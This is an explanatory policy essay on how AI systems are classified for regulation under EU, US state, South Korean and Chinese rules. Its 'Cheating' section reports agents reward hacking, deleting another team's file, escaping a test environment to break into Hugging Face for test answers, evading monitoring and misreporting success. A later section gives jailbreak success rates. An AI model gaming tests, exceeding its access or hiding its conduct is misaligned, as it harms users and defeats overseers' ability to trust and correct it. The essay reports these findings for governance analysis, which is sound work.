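The EU AI Act would now classify such a model as high-risk, because Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits or to reclaim them. The exceptions would not apply, since the model profiles people. This classification depends only on how the model is used. The model would have seemed harmless if judged by its training compute, benchmark scores or range of tasks.

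### When the top class requires generality and high capability

A scheme that reserves its top class for general, highly capable models would leave out ESM3 and the Dutch scoring model. Lowering the capability threshold would not solve this, because neither model is general. Dropping the generality condition but keeping a threshold for overall capability would not work either, because the scoring model was weak by any measure and a protein model has no meaningful score on tests of mathematics and programming.

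The EU AI Act avoids half of this problem by also classifying systems by use. Its list of uses covers the benefits model but not ESM3, since protein design is not listed and nobody would declare an intention to make a weapon. The Act therefore has no category for specialised models in hazardous fields, although the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park included narrow systems with dangerous capabilities in its scope.

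The simplest fix is to put a system in the top class if it has high general capability, dangerous capability in a single hazard area, or a use that gives it power over people's lives. The duties would have to differ for each of these, because testing whether a system can help with weapons makes sense for a protein-design model but not for benefits software, where a right to appeal against a score would be more useful.

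The main argument against a route for hazard areas is the burden it would impose. There are more than a thousand biological tools, many of them from small research groups that use them for medicine, and there is still little evidence that any of them makes an attack more likely. But a regulator need not treat them all alike. In the index, about half of even the most advanced tools required no immediate action. A route based on dangerous capability and availability, regardless of generality, could focus on a small group of tools, provided that governments can examine the tools before developers release them.

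## What else affects risk?

Two systems with the same generality, capability and domain can still differ in how much harm they are likely to do. Suppose two employers buy the same job-application screener. At one, a recruiter reads every application before deciding, while at the other, the screener sends rejections without human review. To capture such differences, researchers have proposed several further properties, including a system's autonomy, number of users, behaviour, safeguards and the company behind it. Adding any of them makes classification harder, so each should give regulators information that the original three do not.

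### Autonomy

Alongside their performance levels, Morris and colleagues define six levels of autonomy according to how a person and an AI system share the work:

| Level | Who does what | Example | Risks they associate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | A person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None beyond the existing ones |
| 1. Tool | A person controls the task and automates dull parts of it | Grammar checker | Loss of skills, disruption of industries |
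| 2. Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Summarising documents | Too much trust, manipulation |
| 3. Collaborator | Person and AI coordinate as equals | Training with a chess program | Treating the AI as human, rapid social change |
| 4. Expert | The AI leads, and a person guides it or does sub-tasks | Scientific discovery, such as protein folding | Mass job losses |
| 5. Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Personal assistant that acts alone | Misalignment, concentration of power |

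A more capable system "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy, but people still choose which level to use. Morris and colleagues give the example of driving. Even when fully self-driving cars are common, people may want ordinary ones for teaching learners, holding driving tests or driving in weather that stops the sensors from working. Autonomy is therefore a choice about deployment and cannot be inferred from a capability score.

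People can also give a system more autonomy than its capability justifies. Morris and colleagues expected level 5 autonomy to require a general system at least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults, but an employer can let a mediocre screening system reject job applicants unsupervised. They also assumed that a level 5 system behaves as people intend without constant oversight and consults them when it should, so an unsupervised agent that cheats has no obvious place on the scale. A regulator would do better to define autonomy by what people check, which an inspector can find out, than by how much trust the system deserves.

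### Profiles of AI agents

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate agents on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, using the generality scale described earlier. Each rating runs from 0 to 5. Goal complexity concerns whether an agent can break a goal into parts and balance them against each other. Efficacy combines how much an agent can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter:

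| Size of the agent's effects | In a simulation | Through people | Directly on the physical world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

An agent that can only observe scores 0 everywhere. Two of their profiles show how the ratings can diverge:

| | ChatGPT-3.5 | Waymo self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 2: a person starts each task and checks the answer | 4: drives itself, with remote help in rare cases |
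| Efficacy | 2: affects the world through what readers do | 4: acts directly on the road |
| Goal complexity | 3: handles complicated requests but plans poorly | 4: balances safety, speed and comfort |
| Generality | 3: many kinds of mental task | 2: driving and navigation |

The chatbot is more general, but the car scores higher on everything else. Some of this is already clear from the domain, since a system that drives a car can obviously kill people. Efficacy is more useful for comparing systems within a domain. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can execute trades worth millions. Both are in finance and could use the same model.

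Goal complexity adds less than autonomy and efficacy do because it is less clearly separate from capability. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe it as a critical dimension of an agent's overall capability, and one of the measures they suggest, the length of the tasks an agent can complete, is already a common test of capability.

A profile describes a deployment and can change without retraining. For instance, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools has the same generality rating as ChatGPT-3.5 but a higher efficacy rating, partly because it can operate other software. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore favour reassessing agents regularly in each deployment, but they don't settle when a modified agent should count as a new one.

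### Counting users

A small flaw can matter if enough people encounter it. A single user may hardly notice a chatbot's slight political bias, but the same bias across millions of conversations could shift public opinion. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), another of the external studies for the Joint Research Centre, proposes using a model's number of users, or reach, as one sign of systemic risk.

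Röttger and colleagues are mainly concerned with political bias, stereotypes, the spread of American cultural norms and misinformation. A model does not have to be at the frontier to cause any of these. They accept that reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe. But they think widely used models are almost certainly already doing some harm, though they do not measure it.

The EU AI Act gives the proposal some support. Under Annex XIII, the Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users there. Recital 111 also treats reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. However, Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, so it is doubtful that popularity alone could place a mediocre model in the class.

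Röttger and colleagues would measure reach in three steps:

1. Each company that offers access to a model, whether or not it developed the model, counts the people who sent it more than a minimum number of requests that month.
2. The company counts registered users by account and unregistered ones by internet address. It also counts customers who connect their own software to the model.
3. The authority adds up the figures from all the companies and compares the model's total with a threshold.

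Suppose a developer reports 3 million chatbot users and 5,000 software customers, one of which runs an app with a million users. The developer's total is 3,005,000. The app's operator also reports its million users, so the authority counts 4,005,000. Some people will be counted twice, but Röttger and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible.

Röttger and colleagues do not set final thresholds for user numbers because there is little public information on how many people use each model. They suggest that companies with a few thousand users should report, which they expect to cover hundreds of companies, and that a model's reach should count as a risk factor only when it has millions of users. The authority could collect reports for several months before setting the thresholds. Röttger and colleagues reject surveys as a way to measure use, partly because users often do not know which version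 of a model they are using. They also reject downloads and news coverage, which measure popularity rather than use.

Their definition covers only people who interact with a model directly. They argue that a broader definition would put nearly every internet user within reach of the major models. The narrow definition works for chatbots but not for systems that make decisions about people. If a recruiter uses a model to screen 5,000 applicants, the recruiter counts as one user and the applicants are not counted. Reach is also a poor measure of the risk of biological weapons, since a single user may be enough to cause the harm. It is most useful for assessing harms that build up through ordinary use, which capability tests mostly don't measure.

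### Cheating

Developers train AI agents partly by rewarding results that pass a check. An agent can learn to exploit flaws in the check instead of doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It includes a measure of how often agents reward hack.

The test has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five repeats of each variant, as Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. These are some of the results, including figures reported in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI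 та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

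Capability scores could not have predicted these cheating rates. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 scored about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but Fable cheated about five times as often.

Earlier British tests support the same conclusion. The UK's AI Security Institute found that every model it checked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests tried to cheat. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, over 475 runs each, so there was no steady trend from one version to the next. CyberScoop reports that the tendency to cheat was unrelated to capability. But the institute, quoted in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, attributes cheating substantially to training techniques "and not just raw capability",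 which implies that capability plays some role.

Capability affects how much damage cheating does. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Less capable agents with the same tendency to cheat would probably have failed. A regulator needs to know both how capable a model is and how often it cheats, because a low cheating rate matters most in a model that could do serious harm by cheating.

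### What a cheating rate leaves out

Gray Swan's figure is an average over 25 scenarios, so it doesn't show whether a model's cheating is confined to one scenario or spread across all of them. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, almost the same as Fable 5.2, and so would a model that cheated occasionally in all 25. The first model has a specific fault that its developer might be able to fix, while the second is unreliable everywhere.

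The rate of cheating also depends on the instructions. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three sets of instructions. Explicit prohibitions and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure reduced the rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more when told not to. A legal threshold of, say, 10% would therefore mean little unless the law also fixed the wording of the instructions.

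Agents may behave differently in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. Among agents of a kind that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Testing agents one at a time would miss this effect, which matters because companies increasingly use agents in teams.

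Evidence from real use is harder to collect. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe monitoring evasion in about 2% of them and severe misrepresentation of success in about 2%. Gray Swan measured different behaviour, so these figures can't confirm or refute its ranking. Researchers can't rely on asking the agents instead, because in the AI Security Institute's experiments, models did not reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

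It is also uncertain how far cheating on ordinary tasks predicts behaviour when more is at stake. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the view that it does in its headline. This view has some support from an Anthropic study, mentioned by InternetUA, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. But a low cheating score is weaker evidence than a high one, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only while it is being tested. The 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra therefore does not show that it would rarely cheat in a power station.

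The Joint Research Centre's *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* proposes combining capability triggers with safety benchmarks, which it says are still developing. This makes sense because a model's behaviour gives information about risk that its capabilities don't. For now, a bad benchmark result is a stronger reason to investigate a model than a good result is to exempt it from duties.

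### One model under two names

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. According to the company's announcement, both use the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

A test of the underlying model's capability would give both products the same result, but a person planning an attack would face different obstacles with each. Testing the finished products could also mislead, because if Fable refused to answer questions about hacking, it might get a low score for skills the model has. A regulator therefore needs separate records of what the model can do, which requests the product blocks and who can get access.

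Gray Swan measures how well safeguards resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around them. In its test of requests for help with biological weapons, a single attempt succeeded against GPT-6.2 Astra 2.9% of the time and against Gemini 4 Neon 6.2% of the time. An attacker can keep trying, however. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, then

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

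With 20 attempts, this comes to 44% for Astra and 72% for Neon. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failures and companies can suspend their accounts. An attacker who jailbreaks a model is also still far from having a working weapon. But the calculation shows why a safeguard that rarely fails can still fail to stop a user who keeps trying.

It seems better to let a model's capability determine its class and its safeguards determine who may use each version. Putting a model in a lower class because it has good safeguards would reward companies for building them, but a provider whose safeguards took its model out of a class might no longer have a duty to maintain them. Safeguards can also disappear, for example if someone steals the model's parameters or trains a downloadable model to stop refusing.

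### Regulating the developer

A government could also regulate the largest developers as companies instead of classifying their models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed this in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, and called it entity-based regulation. Whether the rules applied to a company would depend on something like its annual spending on AI research and development, regardless of how much compute it used for any particular model.

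This approach avoids several problems with model thresholds. A developer could not escape its duties by distilling a large model into a smaller one, and nobody would have to decide whether a modified model was new. The rules could also cover security, internal use of unreleased models and protection for whistleblowers, which are company-wide matters. Small firms would know they were exempt. Some American state laws already take a company's revenue into account.

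The main objection to basing safety duties on company size is that a small company can create a large risk. A small laboratory could train a dangerous protein-design model, and falling costs will let more companies match what only the richest can do today. Röttger and colleagues similarly prefer to count users instead of employees or revenue, because even a small provider may serve many people. They were deciding who should report user numbers, but the same argument applies to safety duties.

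Gray Swan's results offer some support to each side. Faisal reports that OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least, which suggests that a developer's methods matter. But the rates for Google DeepMind's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a regulator cannot predict how a model will behave from its developer alone. Rules for companies would work well alongside rules for models, especially for security and internal use. If they replaced rules for models, they would leave out the small developers of specialised models, which the EU's current classes also miss.

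### The cost of more dimensions

Every property in this section adds some information, but a scheme that included them all would be hard to use. With three levels for each property, generality, capability and domain give 27 combinations. Adding autonomy, reach, behaviour and safeguards gives 2,187. Most of these would never occur, but a regulator would still need rules for deciding which duties apply to any combination.

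Adding properties would also give assessors more to disagree about, even if each one were no harder to judge. If two assessors agreed on each property 90% of the time, independently of the other properties, they would agree on all three original properties 73% of the time, but on all seven only 48%. Real agreement may be lower. In the CSET experiment, participants using the nine-dimension framework agreed on only about half of the separate ratings, although they did slightly better than people using simpler frameworks.

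Experts also disagree about which dimensions to use. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, describe agents by five: interaction with the environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence (staying consistent over time). Unlike Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, they treat learning as a separate dimension and leave out generality. Even an agreed dimension can be ambiguous. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo an efficacy of 1 because the rules of Go constrain it, but they also say it completely masters its simulated world. An assessor who took complete mastery to mean comprehensive control would give it a 3.

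Some of the added properties also change quickly. A customer can raise a system's autonomy by switching off an approval step, and a model can gain a million users in a month. If either change moved the system into a new class, its provider could face new duties before it had time to meet the old ones. Röttger and colleagues add that covering reach would burden more companies, require regulators to have broader expertise and perhaps distract them from frontier risks.

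A regulator can avoid much of this by using the extra properties to choose duties within a class, not to define more classes. Both screeners at the start of this section would remain high-risk hiring systems, but the employer that sends automatic rejections would have to show how an applicant can get a person to review the decision. To apply that rule, an inspector would only need to check whether anyone reads the applications before rejections go out.

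## How do governments combine the dimensions?

The EU AI Act sorts systems by their use, and general-purpose models by their generality and capability. American states cover these dimensions in separate laws. California, New York and Illinois regulate the developers of the largest models, regardless of how the models are used. Colorado regulates automated decisions about people made with any model. South Korea combines both approaches in one law, and China has published guidance that grades risk by three factors together.

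### California's test for frontier models

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sorts models and their developers in three steps:

1. A *foundation model* is one that its developer trained on a broad data set and designed for "generality of output", and that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks.
2. A *frontier model* is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.
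3. A *large frontier developer* is a company that has trained a frontier model, or begun to, and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates.

The law therefore uses generality, capability (with compute as the proxy) and the size of the company. Domain of application plays no part.

The compute condition usually determines which models the law covers. A weather model would stay outside the law even at 10^26 FLOP, because its developer did not design it for general output, but nearly every large language model meets the first condition. California has therefore had less trouble than the EU with the meaning of generality. Its compute threshold is also ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the EU's threshold but below California's.

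These invented cases show how compute and revenue interact:

| Developer | Compute it used | Annual revenue | Duties under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | $20 billion | All of them |
| Start-up with a frontier model | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | $50 million | The basic ones |
| Large company with a smaller model | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | $20 billion | None |
| Company that fine-tunes another developer's frontier model | 10^24 FLOP | Any | None |

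The basic duties are to publish a short report with each new frontier model, to tell the state about critical safety incidents, and not to mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer must also publish a framework for managing such risk and follow it. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. Only large frontier developers can be fined under this law, up to $1 million per violation, so the start-up in the second row faces no fine for ignoring its duties.

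Revenue is a reasonable guide to which companies can afford the paperwork, and including affiliates' revenue stops a rich parent company from counting as small by training its models through a subsidiary. But a laboratory that has raised billions from investors and trained a frontier model would still count as small if it hadn't sold anything yet.

The fourth row differs from the EU's approach. Suppose a company takes a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and spends 6 × 10^25 FLOP modifying it. The company should count as the provider of a new model in the EU, because it used more than a third of the original compute. In California, it is apparently not a frontier developer, because it used less than 10^26 FLOP itself. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's similar law leaves out companies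 that only use, host or build on other developers' models.

### Harm and behaviour in the Californian law

SB 53 also sets an absolute threshold of harm, which determines what a developer has to assess and report, but not which models count as frontier models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. Anthropic's draft federal bill of 2026 used much the same figures to decide when the government could block a release.

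The law similarly requires a developer to report an incident if a frontier model deceives the developer to get around its controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must materially increase catastrophic risk. An agent that deleted another team's file to free up space would probably not qualify. The rule is still useful because developers must report dangerous behaviour, but nobody has to reclassify a model each time its cheating rate changes.

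The legislators acknowledged in their findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and that more legislation may then be needed. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions so that they still describe the frontier, though only the legislature can change them. The department has to consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will apply, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute threshold does well on all three criteria, so the department seems more likely to recommend a different number than a different measure.

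### What New York and Illinois changed

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as sharing one core template. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat California's definitions of a foundation model, a frontier model and catastrophic risk almost word for word. They differ mainly in what they require of the developer:

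| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Large developers must file a disclosure statement | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Yearly independent audit of large developers | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

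According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, New York's original act identified large developers by compute, and the 2026 amendment replaced this test with California's revenue threshold. The amendment also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The shared threshold makes compliance easier for companies that operate in both states, but all three states' laws now miss well-funded laboratories with little revenue.

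Wang and colleagues criticise the earlier New York bill for defining AI in terms of predictions, recommendations and decisions, which suits a credit-scoring tool, while including rules on the theft of model weights that clearly concern generative systems. They find the reverse problem in a New Mexico bill, whose definition covers generated content but which requires disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an output. That requirement makes sense for a model with a few dozen inputs, but very little sense for one trained on much of the internet. New York's amended act drops the wording they criticise. Its definition of an AI model is still broad, but this matters little because the duties apply only to developers of frontier models.

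### Colorado regulates the decision

Colorado's 2024 law on "high-risk" AI systems became the standard American example of classification by domain, although it never took effect. It was due to start on 30 June 2026, but a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, which is due to apply from 1 January 2027. A legal challenge by xAI, the developer of Grok, could delay the replacement (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*).

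The new law drops the class of high-risk systems. It covers automated decision-making technology, which Mondaq describes as technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce outputs, such as scores, rankings or recommendations, that help someone make a decision about an individual. The main duties apply only when the technology "materially influences" a consequential decision in a covered domain. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* lists education and employment among these domains and defines consumers to include job applicants who live in the state.

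The job-application screener is therefore covered if its scores materially influence who gets the job. The version that rejects applicants by fixed rules seems to be covered too, because Colorado's definition requires only computation. Covering this version, which the EU excludes, is an advantage of starting from the decision a system influences. However, the employment domain covers only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, so a tool that ranks freelancers for a short contract may fall outside it.

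In Colorado, an employer could argue that its screener doesn't "materially influence" decisions because its recruiters hardly look at the scores. The EU uses almost the same phrase in its exceptions, but its profiling rule keeps the screener in the high-risk class anyway. Colorado's draft rules include a presumption about when technology has material influence. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asks the state to narrow that presumption. The Chamber also wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. As of October, the draft kept the January start date, and the attorney general promised only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first.

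Other critics think the new law is too weak. It lets applicants correct inaccurate data and, in some cases, ask a person to reconsider a decision. But EPIC, a privacy group, objects that the law exempts many of the organisations likely to make such decisions, and that only the attorney general can enforce it. Morrison Foerster (2026) also finds that the new law drops several of the 2024 law's main requirements, though it still applies broadly to consequential decisions. Colorado kept the domains but reduced the duties, which suggests that the opposition was mostly about cost and liability, and less about which uses belong on the list.

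### Federal practice without public criteria

The federal government has no comparable statute, but in 2026 it began to treat the most capable models as a separate class. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

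The 30-day period and the voluntary status are public, but it is much harder to find out how officials decide that a model belongs in the class and what would lead them to hold it back. In early November, the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

One argument for some secrecy is that a developer could use a published list of the dangerous abilities officials look for, and the scores that worry them, to train a model to fall just short. But a secret test is hard to challenge and easy to apply inconsistently. California's reviewers have to consider whether a developer can know in advance that the law applies to it, and the federal practice would do poorly by that standard. The government could publish the kinds of capability it tests for and the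 steps that follow a bad result, while keeping the test questions secret.

### Banning a capability before it exists

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go much further. It has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

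The bill needs the precursor traits because a ban that began only at superintelligence might come too late to enforce. By the time a regulator could show that a system was superintelligent, the system might already be able to evade control. The traits let the ban apply at an earlier stage, and regulators can look for them in existing systems.

This also creates the bill's main problem, which is that it could ban current AI systems. The libertarian magazine Reason makes this objection in the title of *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Abilities usually appear by degrees, so unless the law sets a threshold for each trait, a current model could be banned for having a weak form of one. Supporters could reply that a pause is meant to catch some present systems, if those systems are already close to being dangerous. That position is consistent, but a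 ban on products people use now is harder to defend than a ban on something nobody has built.

In November, Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. This ban would also need a threshold. Developers already use models to write code and run experiments for the next generation, so a law would have to define when this help becomes self-improvement.

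### South Korea's two tests

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is the closest national counterpart to the EU's arrangement. Its domain test covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in listed areas such as healthcare, energy, hiring and lending. Its capability test uses training compute, and its implementing decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, the same as California's.

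*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* finds that the EU and South Korea are the only jurisdictions in its sample that use a capability trigger and also let an authority designate a model. They are also the only two with binding, economy-wide risk assessment duties that apply to developers of general-purpose models.

The two laws differ more in how they treat generality. The survey breaks definitions of general-purpose AI into six elements. The Korean definitions contain four of them (large scale, training on unlabelled data, advanced performance and high impact) but do not mention the ability to do a variety of tasks. A very large model that did only one thing could therefore cross the Korean threshold, although the EU AI Act could not class it as having systemic risk. This rarely matters at present because almost all the largest models are general,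 but it would if a company trained a specialised scientific model with 10^26 FLOP.

The Korean definitions also describe systems, whereas the EU defines models and systems separately. Risk duties in Korea fall on "AI business operators", a category that includes developers and the companies that deploy their products. In the EU, it is possible that nobody is responsible when a customer uses a general assistant for hiring. This is less likely under the Korean approach, but the developer and the customer may disagree about which of them must carry out the duties.

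### Three factors in China's guidance

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which a national standards committee published in September 2025, grades risk by application scenario, level of intelligence and scale of application. Unlike the EU and South Korean laws, it applies these factors together to each system. It is guidance, so a grade does not by itself create legal duties.

The scenario corresponds to domain of application, and the level of intelligence to capability. Scale, however, is closer to what Röttger and colleagues call reach than to generality. A general system will often have more users than a narrow one, but not always. A transcription model built into every telephone does one thing and has far more users than a laboratory's unreleased assistant, which can do almost anything but has only a few hundred. Like reach, scale is a poor guide to dangers that a single user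 can cause, so a scheme like this works only if a very high grade on one factor can outweigh a low grade on another.

### Twenty jurisdictions compared

Most governments have neither a compute threshold nor a power to designate models. The August 2026 survey covers the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including Japan, Brazil, Kenya and Switzerland. It uses California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP to decide which developers count as frontier. France and Canada have companies that train general-purpose models, Mistral and Cohere, but the survey includes both countries because the estimated compute for those companies' models is below the threshold.

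Five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and the websites of ministries and regulators between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They looked for provisions on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. When a complete search found nothing, they recorded an absence, which most trackers of AI law do not do. Outside experts checked the findings for every jurisdiction.

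| What the survey counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Laws, guidelines, strategies and proposals in scope | 101 |
| Those that define general-purpose AI or something equivalent | 42 |
| Jurisdictions with at least one such definition | 17 of 20 |
| Jurisdictions with provisions in at least three of the four areas | 16 of 20 |
| Provisions that sit in binding law | 22% |
| Binding instruments that define the class of AI | 5 of 20 |

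Of the seventeen jurisdictions with a definition, fifteen decide whether a model is in scope solely by whether it fits a written description, produces a certain kind of content, or both. More than two-thirds of all the definitions don't mention the ability to do a variety of tasks. Many of these define "generative AI" by its output, such as text or images. Output type is a poor guide to how general a system is, since a portrait generator and a frontier assistant could both fit such a definition.

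The binding rules mostly concern use. Prohibitions on what someone does with a system outnumber prohibitions on what a system can do by nearly four to one. This is understandable for countries that have to regulate models built elsewhere, since they have much more authority over a local bank or employer than over a laboratory in California. But because the rules apply to use, enforcement often has to wait until someone has done harm.

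The researchers counted each section of a document as one provision, so a long guideline can add more to the total than a short, strict law. They also based their categories partly on the EU AI Act, which they acknowledge helps to explain why the EU covers those categories best. To test for another possible distortion, they removed twelve instruments that qualified only because they defined a type such as generative AI, and the main pattern became stronger. The sample isn't representative of the world, and it leaves out the United States, China and all military uses. Within the sample, though, the finding that few governments bind the developer seems robust.

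### The four examples under four sets of rules

The table applies four sets of rules to the recurring examples. It assumes that the transcription model took 10^24 FLOP to train, that the protein-design model is the largest ESM3, and that a large company trained the assistant with more than 10^26 FLOP. The Chinese entries are inferences from the framework's three factors, not official grades.

| Example | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | South Korea's AI Basic Act | China's framework |
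|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job-application screener | High-risk | Not covered | Probably high-impact | Sensitive scenario, low intelligence |
| Speech-transcription model | Not general-purpose; a product built on it may be high-risk | Not covered | Below the compute line; a product may be high-impact | Depends on scenario and scale |
| Protein-design model | Probably not general-purpose | Not covered | Below the compute line; research is probably not a listed use | Possibly hazardous scenario, small scale |
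| Frontier assistant | General-purpose with systemic risk; also high-risk if its provider does not exclude such uses | Frontier model from a large developer | Above the compute line; high-impact in listed uses | High intelligence, large scale, many scenarios |

The laws differ most clearly on the screener. The EU and South Korea both list hiring, while California's SB 53 does not cover it because the law was written for catastrophic risk. Discrimination law still limits which screeners a California employer can use. Colorado would also cover the screener, so a company selling it across the United States could face duties in Colorado because of what the product does, but none under the frontier laws of three other states.

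The rules for the transcription model differ less than they seem to. None of the three laws treats the model itself as dangerous, and in the EU and South Korea the duties depend entirely on the product that uses it. A system that transcribes podcasts would have few duties or none, while one that also scored job applicants on their recorded answers would be subject to the same rules as the screener. Scale could matter only under the Chinese framework, where a very widely used transcription service might receive a higher grade than a little-used one with the same accuracy.

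None of the three laws covers the protein-design model. It is too specialised for the EU's definition, and its compute is a hundredth of the threshold in California and South Korea. Lowering California's threshold to 10^23 FLOP would still not cover it, because the Californian law applies only to models designed for general output. South Korea could cover it more easily by lowering its threshold, since the Korean definitions do not require a variety of tasks. The Chinese framework is the only one of the four with no minimum for generality or compute, so an assessor could give weight to a hazardous field even when few people use the model.

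All four sets of rules cover the frontier assistant, but for different reasons. California's rules depend only on the model's design, its training compute and its developer's revenue. The rules in the EU and South Korea also depend on what the assistant is used for, so using it for hiring can bring further duties. A slightly smaller assistant, trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, would be classified as having systemic risk in the EU unless its provider successfully contested that presumption, but it would fall below the compute thresholds in California and South Korea.

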